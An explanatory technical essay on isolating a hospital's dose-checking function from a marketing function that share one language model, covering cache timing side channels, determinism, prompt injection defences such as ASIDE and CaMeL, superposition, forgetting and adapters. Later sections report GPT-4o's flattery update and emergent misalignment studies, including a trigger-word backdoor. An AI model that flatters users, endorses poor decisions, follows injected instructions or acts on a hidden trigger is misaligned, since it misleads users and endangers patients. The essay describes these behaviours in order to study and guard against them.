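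Reusing cached tokens can change a request's output because the engine may group the numbers it adds differently. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a routine handles tokens in blocks of 32, so it processes 128 tokens at once in four blocks. If 80 of them are already cached and it handles the other 48 separately, it uses three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, and adding five partial sums may round differently from adding four. When Qin and colleagues compared cached and uncached runs of Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM's default settings, only 3 of 14 matched exactly. Routines that lay out cached and new tokens the same way avoid this problem.

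The cache also affects timing. If newsletter requests push the dose checker's instructions out of the cache, the model has to process those instructions again, which delays the next dose check. One aircraft partition can similarly slow another by displacing its data from a shared cache.

Timing can reveal information too. *Mirage* (2026) explains that the first token of a response arrives much sooner when the request's opening text is already in the cache. Someone who times their own requests may therefore learn whether another user recently sent the same text, which matters if that text contains a patient's details. This threatens confidentiality, whereas aircraft partitioning is mainly meant to stop one function from disrupting another.

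An operator can prevent such leaks by giving each user a separate cache or by adding a secret value (a salt) to the text before looking it up. *Mirage* notes that both methods prevent users from sharing cached work. Hiding the time difference instead would mean delaying nearly every fast response to match the slowest. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes separating private entries and sharing the rest, which adds the risk of misclassifying an entry.

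The hospital should lose little reuse by fully separating the dose checker from the marketing writer. A request can reuse cached text only where it matches from the first token onwards, and the two functions have different instructions. They would still compete for cache space even with separate keys, so the operator would also need to reserve part of the cache for the dose checker.

### When one function's answers cannot depend on the other

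With separate caches, newsletter text can reach the dose checker only if some software puts it in the dose checker's context. This could happen by accident, for example if both functions search the same document library and the marketing writer saves its drafts there. The engineer should list such routes, as an avionics integrator lists the ports between partitions.

If the contexts are separate, a little notation shows what else is needed. Write the dose checker's output as

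y = F(x, s, W, D, b),

where x is the context, s is the random seed used to choose tokens, W is the weights, D is the hardware and software configuration, and b is everything else happening on the server. The output is independent of the marketing writer's activity if

F(x, s, W, D, b) = F(x, s, W, D, b′) for any b and b′.

Zhao and colleagues proved this for CoRun one token at a time. In two runs with the same context, suitable routines give the same scores for the first token, and the same seed then picks the same token. Adding that token to both contexts keeps them identical, so the same argument applies to each later token until the answer is complete. The proof requires each request to have its own sequence of random numbers, because otherwise a newsletter request could use a number that the dose checker would have received.

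Vosti has the more thorough evidence. Qin and colleagues proved the property for their engine, and all 5,488 of their exact comparisons across seven models matched. Zhao and colleagues' own test covered 32 prompts per model, with at most eight output tokens each. So with frozen weights, separate contexts and suitable numerical routines, an operator can remove run-time interference with the dose checker's answers. The answers may still be wrong, but they will match those it gave when the hospital tested it alone.

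Changes to the marketing writer can affect the dose checker without any training, because they can lead the operator to change the configuration D, which has to stay fixed. Detent's settings are fastest when the operator tunes them to the server's traffic. Xin and colleagues found that processing could take 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for another type of workload. If the marketing team switches from short posts to long reports, the operator may want to tune the server again, and the new settings can change how the dose checker's sums round. The hospital should treat retuning as a change of configuration and repeat the dose checker's tests.

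### Timing remains

None of these guarantees covers timing. An engine that never produced an output would still count as deterministic under Qin and colleagues' definition. Someone has to bound the timing separately, as with the seL4 proof.

Making one request's output repeatable can slow down the other requests in its batch. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), adding one such request to a batch of ordinary ones forced the engine to use slower batch-invariant routines for the whole batch, and throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second. LLM-42 avoids this by generating text with the fast routines, checking only the requests that need repeatable output, and redoing any tokens that fail the check.

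Reading prompts one at a time, as CoRun does, creates queues. Zhao and colleagues observed that requests behind a long prompt must wait for it. If three newsletter prompts are ahead of a dose check and each takes 0.4 seconds to read, the dose check starts 1.2 seconds late. To limit this delay, the operator can cap the length of newsletter prompts and let dose checks go to the front of the queue. A dose check then waits for at most one newsletter prompt.

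A bound like this is probably enough for a pharmacist, who can wait an extra second. It would be harder to justify for a control loop, because an inference engine continually changes which requests it batches together, and AMC 20-193 does not cover software that allocates processing work dynamically.

### Two functions in one context

Sometimes the functions have to work on the same text. Suppose the marketing writer drafts a leaflet about a new drug, and the dose checker then reviews the doses in the same conversation. Each new token can depend on everything earlier in the context, so an instruction to keep the leaflet's tone reassuring might also soften the dose checker's warning.

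The model could also mistake text in the leaflet for an instruction. The leaflet may contain the sentence "Take two tablets every four hours", which is an instruction to patients but data for the dose checker to examine. In a conventional program, the programmer decides which input is data, and the program does not treat it as instructions. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and has to infer which is which. Someone could also hide instructions to the model in a document, which is known as prompt injection.

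One way to measure how well a model separates instructions from data is to put the same small task in the instructions and then in the data. A model that separates them perfectly does the task in the first case and ignores it in the second. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev et al., 2024) introduced the first quantitative measure of this separation and tested nine leading models of the time. None had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. Putting the instructions in the system prompt, which the developer normally controls, and the data in the user's message did not reliably keep them apart. Careful prompting, automated prompt optimisation and fine-tuning did not produce a model that separated them reliably and remained useful.

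Newer models may make this mistake less often, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to current error rates. But a lower error rate does not create a partition, which has to keep the functions separate whatever the other function's text contains.

*ASIDE* (2025) proposes making the model represent instructions and data differently from the start of processing. Normally, a word becomes the same list of numbers wherever it appears. ASIDE rotates this list if the word is part of the data. For example, if the list had two numbers and the rotation were a quarter turn, a word represented as (3, 1) in an instruction would be represented as (−1, 3) in the data. The rotation keeps the word's information and marks the word as data. Developers can add it to an existing model without repeating the original training.

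Models with ASIDE scored better on Zverev and colleagues' measure, even without safety training. ASIDE improves on a heading such as "document follows" because ordinary software applies the rotation and the text cannot remove it. After the rotation, the same weights process both kinds of token, and the model still has to learn to treat them differently. Nothing physically prevents a data token from influencing the model as an instruction would.

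### Checks outside the model

CaMeL, a design for AI systems that use other software, puts the boundary outside the model. One model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another reads untrusted documents but cannot take actions. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before every action, it checks whether the rules allow that action to use data from those sources.

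For the leaflet, the plan might be to extract the doses, compare them with the hospital's approved list and report any differences. The plan has no step for updating a patient's record, even if a sentence in the leaflet tells the model to do so. A rule can also forbid the interpreter from writing anything from a marketing document into a patient's record.

CaMeL is much closer to aircraft partitioning. The platform enforces the boundary from outside the functions, and engineers can examine the rules without understanding the weights. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, which restricts the resources a program can use. A sandbox that permits email may still let a manipulated model send out confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message based on where the data came from.

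CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, which still has features that make programs hard to analyse before they run. The paper recommends a stricter language because these features prevent strong guarantees about where information can flow.

Even a perfect interpreter could not ensure that the model reads the leaflet correctly. If the leaflet's text causes the model to report a dose of 50 mg as 5 mg, the interpreter will compare the wrong number with the approved list without breaking any rule. As on an aircraft, the receiver has to check the data independently. An ordinary program could search the leaflet for every number followed by a unit and compare the results with the model's.

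### The weights

The hospital group could go further and give the dose checker its own server, with its own copy of the model. The two functions would then share no batch, cache or processor, and newsletter traffic could not delay a dose check. But both copies would contain the same weights, so the dose checker could still write newsletters. If the model had learned in training to confuse micrograms with milligrams, the marketing writer might put that error in a leaflet and the dose checker might approve it.

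## How functions interfere through shared weights

Even when newsletter requests cannot change the dose checker's answers, the shared weights can interfere with dose checking in two ways. Text in a prescription can activate parts of the model trained for other purposes, and training the model for newsletters can change how it checks doses. Both effects depend on how a model stores many things in the same weights.

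### Overlapping directions

Researchers who study the inside of language models often describe the activations in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "the patient is a child" or "this text is an advertisement". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treated each feature as a direction in the space of activations. If feature j has direction w_j and strength x_j, the activations are

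h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + …

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. A model can represent more than m features if their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The overlap does little harm as long as most features are absent from most inputs.

To read feature i, a later layer takes the dot product of h and w_i, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. If every direction has length 1, this gives

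w_i · h = x_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) x_j,

where the sum covers every other active feature j. The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference on feature i.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, set 120 degrees apart so that each pair has an overlap of −0.5. Suppose the features are "child", "kidney disease" and "pregnant". If only "child" is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Networks commonly apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and in this case it removes the interference completely. If "child" and "kidney disease" are both active, each reads only 0.5. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the activations are zero, the same as if none were present, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases.

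Shi and colleagues explain why an engineer can't identify such overlaps just by looking for neurons that respond to both prescriptions and advertisements. If a model stores two features in directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to its neurons, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features don't interfere with each other. The engineer has to compare the directions themselves, which nobody knows in advance for a trained model.

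### Average and worst-case interference

Larger spaces allow much smaller overlaps. Take a layer with 4,096 dimensions and features in random directions. The squared overlap of two such directions averages 1/4,096, so a typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016. Now let 100 other features be active, each at strength 1. If their contributions have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically

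√100 × 1/64 ≈ 0.16.

This is small compared with a signal of 1. But the average overlap, ignoring sign, is about 0.0125, so if all 100 contributions have the same sign, they add up to about 1.2. An absent feature then gives a stronger reading than a present one.

Some combinations are even worse. If the layer represents 100,000 features, the 100 that overlap most strongly with feature i in one direction have an average overlap of about 0.053, so together they contribute about 5.3.

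The difference between 0.16 and 1.2 resembles the difference between average and worst-case execution time. With random signs, the interference exceeds 1 in fewer than one in ten billion trials, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss such a case. Someone who knew the directions could produce one on the first attempt. Bechtel and Yun similarly found far larger delays when they aimed their attack programs at a single memory bank.

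An analyst can also calculate a bound on the interference, much like the one for memory delays. If at most k other features are active, none stronger than 1, and no overlap is larger than μ, the interference is at most kμ. To guarantee that it stays within 0.1 with 100 other features active, μ must be at most 0.001. A theorem called the Welch bound limits how small the largest overlap can be. It implies that a layer with at least twice as many features as dimensions would need at least about 500,000 dimensions to reach 0.001.

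A tighter bound than kμ would not help much if the layer has to read every feature with the same linear calculation. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that, if the reading must be accurate for every combination of active features, the required width grows almost as the square of the number of active features. A decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input needs a width only roughly proportional to that number, but it takes much more computation than one step of a layer.

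Trained networks differ from this example in several ways:

- **Directions.** Training doesn't place features at random. In small trained models, features that rarely occur together can share opposite directions at little cost, while features that often occur together may point in similar directions and strengthen each other. Elhage and colleagues found that a feature often interferes with only a few others.
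- **Filtering.** A network can subtract a small amount from each reading before applying ReLU. Subtracting 0.2 removes interference of 0.16 and reduces a signal of 1 to 0.8. Interference of 1.2 still comes through as 1.0.
- **Inputs.** The features of a real prescription are not independent. Old age, kidney disease and a long list of medicines tend to appear together, so their contributions may not cancel as random ones would.
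- **Shape.** Some concepts in language models take up several dimensions or lie along a curve, so a single direction does not describe them.

The figures of 0.16 and 1.2 are therefore not estimates for any real model. The example shows that an average over typical inputs gives little information about the worst input. The departures from randomness can make that input either harmless or common.

### Packing many circuits into one network

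A function has to calculate with features as well as store them. A circuit is a group of weights that carries out one such calculation. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) asked how many small networks, each doing its own task, a designer could fit into one larger network with too few neurons to give each small network separate neurons.

Bushnaq and Mendel identified two kinds of interference. Because the directions overlap, a small network that should receive no input still picks up a little of what the others receive. The small networks also share neurons, so a neuron may get conflicting inputs when two networks run at once. They dealt with these conflicts by copying each neuron of a small network onto many neurons of the large one and averaging the results, so that a few wrong values do little harm. The remaining interference stays manageable if only a few small networks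 are active at a time and each tolerates some noise.

Some of the mathematics was wrong, because the errors grew too quickly over several layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, changed the construction to fix this. Let D be the number of neurons in each layer of the large network, d the number in each circuit, and z the number of circuits active at once. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, the largest number of circuits that can work for every input is about

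T = D² / (z²d²).

For example, a layer of 4,096 neurons could hold 1,024 separate circuits of four neurons each. If only one circuit is active at a time, superposition could raise the limit to about a million. With 10 active at once, the limit falls to about 10,500, and with 32 it is back to 1,024, so sharing neurons gains nothing. The condition for keeping the average error small is looser by a factor of z, so with 32 active circuits it would allow about 33,000. A designer who checked only the average could therefore include about 32 times too many circuits.

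These errors spread in a way that has no equivalent on a single-core aircraft computer, where a partition's program stops running when its window closes. A circuit's weights remain part of the calculation even when the circuit is inactive. According to Linsefors and Bushnaq, signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones, pass through their weights and return to the active circuits in the next layer as noise. The error therefore depends on the total number of circuits in the network, including the inactive ones. The researchers control this error by ensuring that small disturbances leave an inactive circuit's neurons at zero.

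Under the stated assumptions, a designer who can choose all the weights can keep the errors small, but the result does not show that training will find such weights. The worst-case estimate treats the errors as random draws from a bell curve, so it is much weaker than a proof that covers every input. The construction also assumes that the weights of different circuits are unrelated, and Linsefors and Bushnaq warn that errors in circuits doing similar things can add up systematically. Circuits for adult and children's doses could easily be that similar.

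*Rotations in Superposition* tested a modified version of the construction by setting the weights by hand. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits of four neurons each, where only 250 would have fitted separately. Each circuit rotated a pair of numbers by its own angle, once per layer, whenever a switch for that circuit was on. The average circuit did better than a trivial guess for the first three of five rotations. The worst case was less encouraging:

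| Circuits active at once | Rotations for which every circuit beat the trivial guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

Once the noise was large enough to turn on neurons that should have stayed off, those neurons let through more noise, which turned on others. The errors then grew much faster than the theory predicted. In the discussion of the post, one of its authors said that the theory works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. That would limit a network of this size to 250 circuits, which would leave no superposition. Wider networks have more room, and the same condition allows about 4,200 circuits in 4,096 neurons.

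Some evidence suggests that training can produce shared circuits. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to calculate 100 simple functions. When training minimised the squared error, the network calculated half the functions and ignored the rest. When training penalised large errors more heavily, each function used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. An earlier version of the experiment had seemed to show sharing under squared error, but the advantage of sharing disappeared once other researchers removed an unintended shortcut in the task. These networks had only one layer of neurons, so they avoided the noise that builds up over several layers.

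Real models may contain far fewer independent circuits than the theory allows. *Rotations in Superposition* reports Bushnaq's early impression that GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, rarely has more independent pieces than neurons in a layer. The post suggests that models instead reuse general circuits. For example, "the Eiffel Tower is in" and "the capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so one circuit could serve both.

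### Circuits shared by several tasks

If functions reuse the same circuit, the main danger is a common-mode fault, in which one defect makes several functions fail together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model and used it to trace which features led to a particular answer.

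In one test, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the calculation used the same features in all three languages, and other features then produced the answer in the right language. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave synonyms in all three languages. This is stronger evidence of sharing than a resemblance between features, because it shows that the model's answers depended on the shared part. The researchers also found that features for adding numbers were active when the model worked out a journal's year of publication from its volume number, even though the prompt did not ask for addition.

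Lindsey and colleagues obtained useful explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these explanations describe a replacement model that does not perfectly reproduce the original. But other studies have found similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of their case studies using the model's ordinary neurons, with analogous results. *The Same but Different* found evidence that models use the same circuit for the same grammatical process in English and Chinese. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing in later layers.

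Most of these experiments compare one task in several languages, which involves a weaker form of sharing than two unrelated functions would need. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents evidence of more general sharing. It uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to identify the representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The model could report them, keep them active on request and use them for intermediate steps in reasoning it did not write out. Many different later calculations could also take them as inputs.

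Such a workspace, if it works as described, is a little like a data bus shared by many functions. A dose check that works from weight to daily limit to single dose might pass its intermediate results through the same representations as a newsletter function that compares two slogans. The comparison has limits, because an avionics integrator can list what may write to a bus and enforce the list.

If the hospital's two functions share a circuit for units of measurement, training the model to write units more casually in newsletters could change how the dose checker reads them.

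### Forgetting and regressions

A single linear layer shows how training for one function changes another. Let the layer's output be W · v for an input v. During fine-tuning, the model receives a newsletter with input u, and its output is too low by e. The simplest correction replaces W with W + eu. If u has length 1, this fixes the newsletter exactly. It also changes the output for a dose check with input v by

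e(u · v).

The change depends on how much the two inputs overlap, just as interference between features does. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 random corrections of size 1, the dose check's output moves by about 0.16 if the effects have random signs and 1.2 if they all have the same sign. Real training involves many layers and repeated corrections, and it also has a consistent goal. A hundred examples of a cheerful style push the weights in similar directions, so there is less reason to expect their side effects to cancel.

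In 1989, the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen described the most severe form of this problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They taught a small network to add one to a number, then to add two, and the network quickly lost the first skill. Luo and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning language models with one to seven billion parameters on a series of new tasks reduced their general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. The larger models lost more, possibly because they performed better to begin with.

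Forgetting can affect safeguards too. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models that had learned to refuse harmful requests and found that even harmless training data made them refuse less reliably. This is closer to the hospital's situation than a deliberate attack would be, since the marketing team would presumably supply harmless newsletters.

A regression is a task that worked before an update and fails after it. Average scores can hide regressions. If the dose checker gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right before an update and 960 after it, the update may have fixed 10 cases and broken none, or fixed 50 and broken 40. If one of those 40 involves a common drug for children, the update has made the hospital less safe. The hospital therefore needs to compare the results for each case before and after the update.

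Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. On questions about whether a number was prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Critics pointed out that an earlier version of the test contained only prime numbers, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "not prime" would seem to have lost the skill. The test that gave these figures included both kinds of number, but a model that favoured one answer would also score near 50%. The drop would be a problem for a hospital that relied on the old behaviour, whatever the cause, but the comparison cannot show whether training for another task caused it, because OpenAI did not publish what it had changed.

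OpenAI did explain a later case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse poor decisions. The company withdrew the update within days. It said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including a training signal based on users' ratings, and that together these had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in standard tests, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. An integrator would make the same mistake by verifying each component alone without first showing that the components do not interfere.

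### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can cause forgetting, which weakens something the model already did, but it can also produce new behaviour in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning its flaws. The examples contained no discussion of ethics, politics or AI.

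They then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including dangerous advice and praise for enslaving humans, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the model's rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

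Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause misalignment. A model trained on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned when the user in the training conversations said they needed the code for a computer security class. Since the insecure code was identical, the difference must have come from what the surrounding conversation implied about the assistant.

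In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger word. Without the trigger, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time, but with it, the rate on the selected questions was about 50%. A hospital that tested the model without knowing the trigger would probably have approved it.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in open models using other training data, including bad medical advice. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and almost always wrote coherently. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. It therefore does not require code, a particular company's model or a very large network.

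*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) proposes an explanation based on shared features. The researchers compared a model's features before and after fine-tuning and found that one, which they associated with morally dubious characters, became more active. Amplifying this feature made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, training strengthens a general representation of a bad character because that is easier than learning bad coding separately, and every function that uses the representation changes. Requesting the insecure code for a security class doesn't change the code, but it gives the model no reason to represent the assistant as malicious.

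*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts overlapped to a moderate or high degree, as one would expect if training had changed something they shared. Activations recorded before fine-tuning could also help predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Engineers might eventually use such predictions to decide which functions to retest most carefully, but the predictions do not put an upper bound on the damage. Zhang and colleagues also tried several learning schedules, but none clearly gave better alignment for the same success on the narrow task.

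These experiments used deliberately harmful training data, so their rates do not apply to a model fine-tuned on good newsletters. But they make it hard to rule out interference on the grounds that two functions have nothing in common, because code security and opinions about human slavery seem at least as far apart as newsletters and drug doses.

### Benefits of sharing and ways to limit the harm

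Much of what makes a language model useful also comes from sharing. Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 language datasets phrased as instructions, then tested it on kinds of task left out of the training. Fine-tuning improved its performance on these tasks, and it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model received examples. Similarly, a dose checker may correctly interpret an unusual abbreviation because the shared model was also trained on a discharge letter containing it. A separate model trained only on prescriptions would be easier to isolate but might miss more overdoses.

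Aircraft designers faced a related trade-off with the autopilot and autothrottle, but they could redesign the two functions and choose which data to pass between them. Someone who trains a language model gets the helpful and harmful effects of shared weights together and has no list of which effects those are.

Developers can reduce the harmful effects. A simple method is to include old dose-checking examples in the training for newsletters, so that training also corrects any damage to them. Another is to make changes to important weights expensive. In elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, training minimises

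L(W) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (W_i − W_i*)².

Here L is the error on the new task, W_i* is the old value of weight i, and F_i estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The constant λ sets the balance between learning the new task and protecting the old one. The method reduced forgetting in networks that learned a series of image tasks or Atari games. But if both functions depend heavily on the same weights, the developer has to accept worse performance on one of them.

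Restricting the size of the change has a similar drawback. Biderman and colleagues (2024) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. LoRA preserved more of the model's other abilities but usually learned the new task less well.

Emergent misalignment is sometimes easy to reverse. In the OpenAI study, further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. Other researchers have tried to prevent the misalignment with a method that resembles the security class control. During training, they add an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to connect the two, and they remove the instruction when people use the model. This reduces the spillover, although the behaviour may return if a user gives a similar instruction.

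All these methods depend on examples or measurements of what the developer wants to keep. Mixing in old dose checks protects performance on the drugs and patients they cover, and perhaps on similar ones, but the model could still get worse at checking a rare drug that appears in none of them. The methods lower the failure rate on tests, which is useful but doesn't guarantee a limit on the damage the next update can do.

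Several functions can be stored in the same parameters and trained without much interference. *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to store many models in a single set of parameters and retrieve each one individually. Each model could go through thousands of training steps without significantly disturbing the others. This worked because the researchers arranged the separation before training began, whereas an ordinary language model learns all its functions together.

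## Methods for giving each function its own part of a model

Developers can also separate functions more directly by reserving some of a model's weights for each one. Fine-tuning the marketing writer then changes only its own weights, and the dose checker can run without them. The strength of this guarantee depends on whether training for one function can ever change weights that another uses, and on what decides which weights process a request.

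### Frozen weights and an outside selector

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task its own network, which they called a column. Once a column had learned its task, they froze its weights. The next column then learned another task, with extra connections that let it use the first column's activations. In one layer, the two columns compute

y_1 = F(W_1 x_1)

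y_2 = F(W_2 x_2 + U x_1),

where x_1 and x_2 are the activations from each column's previous layer, and U holds the weights of the extra connections. Training the second column changes W_2 and U, and neither appears in the first equation. The first column's output therefore stays exactly the same, however long the second column trains. Rusu and colleagues described these networks as "immune to forgetting". On Atari and 3D maze games, the networks outperformed common methods based on pretraining and fine-tuning, partly because later columns could reuse what earlier ones had learned.

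Earlier columns can influence later ones, but not the reverse. If the dose checker is the first column and the marketing writer the second, no change to the marketing writer can affect the dose checker, but retraining the dose checker changes the marketing writer's inputs. Rushby thought this kind of one-way partition was probably moot for aircraft. It is easy to build in a neural network, and it suits a critical function that shares a model with an unimportant one.

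The drawback is that the model grows faster than the number of functions. If all columns are equally wide and fully connected to the earlier ones, K columns need K(K + 1)/2 tables of weights per layer, which is three for two functions and 55 for ten.

*PackNet* (2017), by Mallya and Lazebnik, instead fits several tasks into a network of fixed size. The developer trains the whole network for the first task, deletes the weights that matter least, retrains the rest briefly and freezes them. The deleted positions are then free for the next task. A mask records which weights each task uses. In a layer of 16 million weights, the dose checker might keep 8 million and the marketing writer 4 million, leaving 4 million for a third function. Later functions can read the frozen weights of earlier ones but cannot change them.

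In tests on several types of image-recognition network, *PackNet* achieved accuracy comparable to that of separately trained networks and lost very little accuracy on earlier tasks. This loss comes from deleting weights, which happens before training on the next task starts. A hospital could therefore measure the loss once, by testing the dose checker after its weights are frozen, and later training would not add to it.

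**Adapters.** With language models, developers more often leave the whole original model frozen and train a small set of extra weights, or adapter, for each function. In LoRA, the most common type, a layer computes

y = F((W + B_f A_f) x)

for function f, where W belongs to the frozen base model. Take a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter consists of a table A_f with 16 rows of 4,096 numbers and a table B_f with 4,096 rows of 16. Together they have

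2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072

weights, or 0.78% as many as W.

Without adapters, a correction for newsletters also changes dose checks to the extent that the two functions' inputs overlap. Adapters prevent this by putting the correction in the marketing writer's A and B, which the dose checker never uses. The correction doesn't change the dose checker for any input, so nobody needs to know how the two functions' features overlap.

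As with functions that share a model without adapters, this guarantee assumes that the server's configuration stays fixed. It also depends on the selector, the program that decides which adapter to attach to each request. If the selector attaches the marketing adapter to a dose check, the hospital's tests no longer apply to the function that is running. The selector's job is similar to that of the memory tables on an aircraft computer, so it needs the same level of assurance as the most critical function it serves. This is achievable because the selector can be a short program with a fixed table that assigns an adapter to each application.

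A selector that reads the request's text would be much harder to verify, because an advertisement pasted into a patient's notes might make a dose check look like a marketing request. The selector must also attach only the intended adapter. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that performance generally fell when they added several LoRA adapters together.

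The functions still share all of the base model's weights, which make up more than 99% of the layer in the example above. Both functions therefore have the base model's errors unless their adapters happen to correct them. The dose checker can also still write newsletters, because the base model learned how before anyone added an adapter. If the hospital replaces the base model, it has to retrain every adapter and retest every function, much as a new processor on an aircraft requires every supplier's timing evidence to be re-examined.

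An adapter can hold an ability that the base model lacks if the developer keeps the relevant text out of the base model's training. Roland and colleagues trained a base model with 800 million parameters on general web text, code and scientific papers, then gave it separate adapters for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With one adapter attached, the model was about as weak on the other three subjects as a model that had never seen text about them. The researchers noted that LoRA benefited from the small amounts of specialist text they used and may lack the capacity to learn a subject from much more data.

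### Steering what each example can change

Adapters separate what functions learn after the base model is finished. Gradient masking aims to separate them during the original training. For each training example, a computer calculates a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would alter the error. Ordinary training then adjusts every weight accordingly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these adjustments, depending on the example. In its simplest form, the change to the weights is

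ΔW = −r M(z) G(z),

where G(z) is the gradient for example z, r is the size of each training step, and the mask M(z) multiplies each weight's gradient by 0 or 1. The masks operate only during learning. When the model runs, all its weights take part, so the developer has to delete or switch off a region to remove what it learned.

In a small experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the image from them. They used masks to direct the digits 0 to 4 into the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 into the last 16. They then trained a second decoder that received only the last 16 numbers. It could reproduce 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it gave nearly the same image every time. Leaving digits out of the training would not have separated the two groups in this way, because a network trained on one group could also encode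 the other with little error.

Functions separated less cleanly in language models. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues directed the learning from 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", into 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting these units hurt the model's performance on general text even more than on virology text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, then tried to restore its virology knowledge by training it on two examples.

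After the deletion, the model's loss was 0.182 higher on virology text and 0.032 higher on general text. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, so that probability was typically about 17% lower on virology text and 3% lower on general text. The larger drop on virology text shows that the masks concentrated virology in the chosen units, but a drop of 17% means that the model retained a good deal of its virology knowledge.

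Masks can also affect unlabelled text, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. When they directed the learning for the word "California" into a single dimension of another model's activations, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that dimension too. Once labelled examples have created a useful feature in the chosen region, the feature also reduces errors on similar unlabelled examples, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn it.

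Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, as they would be for any large collection of web text. But it could also draw in features that another function needs. If the marketing region absorbs drug names because newsletters mention them, switching that region off could make the dose checker worse.

### Leakage and recovery

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter method called selective gradient masking. The developer sorts the training examples into three groups:

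- Examples known to concern the isolated subject change only the weights reserved for it.
- For examples known to concern something else, the reserved weights are off, so the model learns to work without them.
- Examples that are uncertain or unlabelled train the whole model in the normal way.

If every example fell into the first two groups and no other weights were shared, the subject could not affect the rest of the model. Leakage comes mainly from the third group. To measure it, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) and 64 of 2,048 other units in each layer for Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled.

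With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million tokens of it without any masking. After the researchers removed the reserved weights, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Larger models leaked less, but the largest had only 64 million parameters, far fewer than leading language models have.

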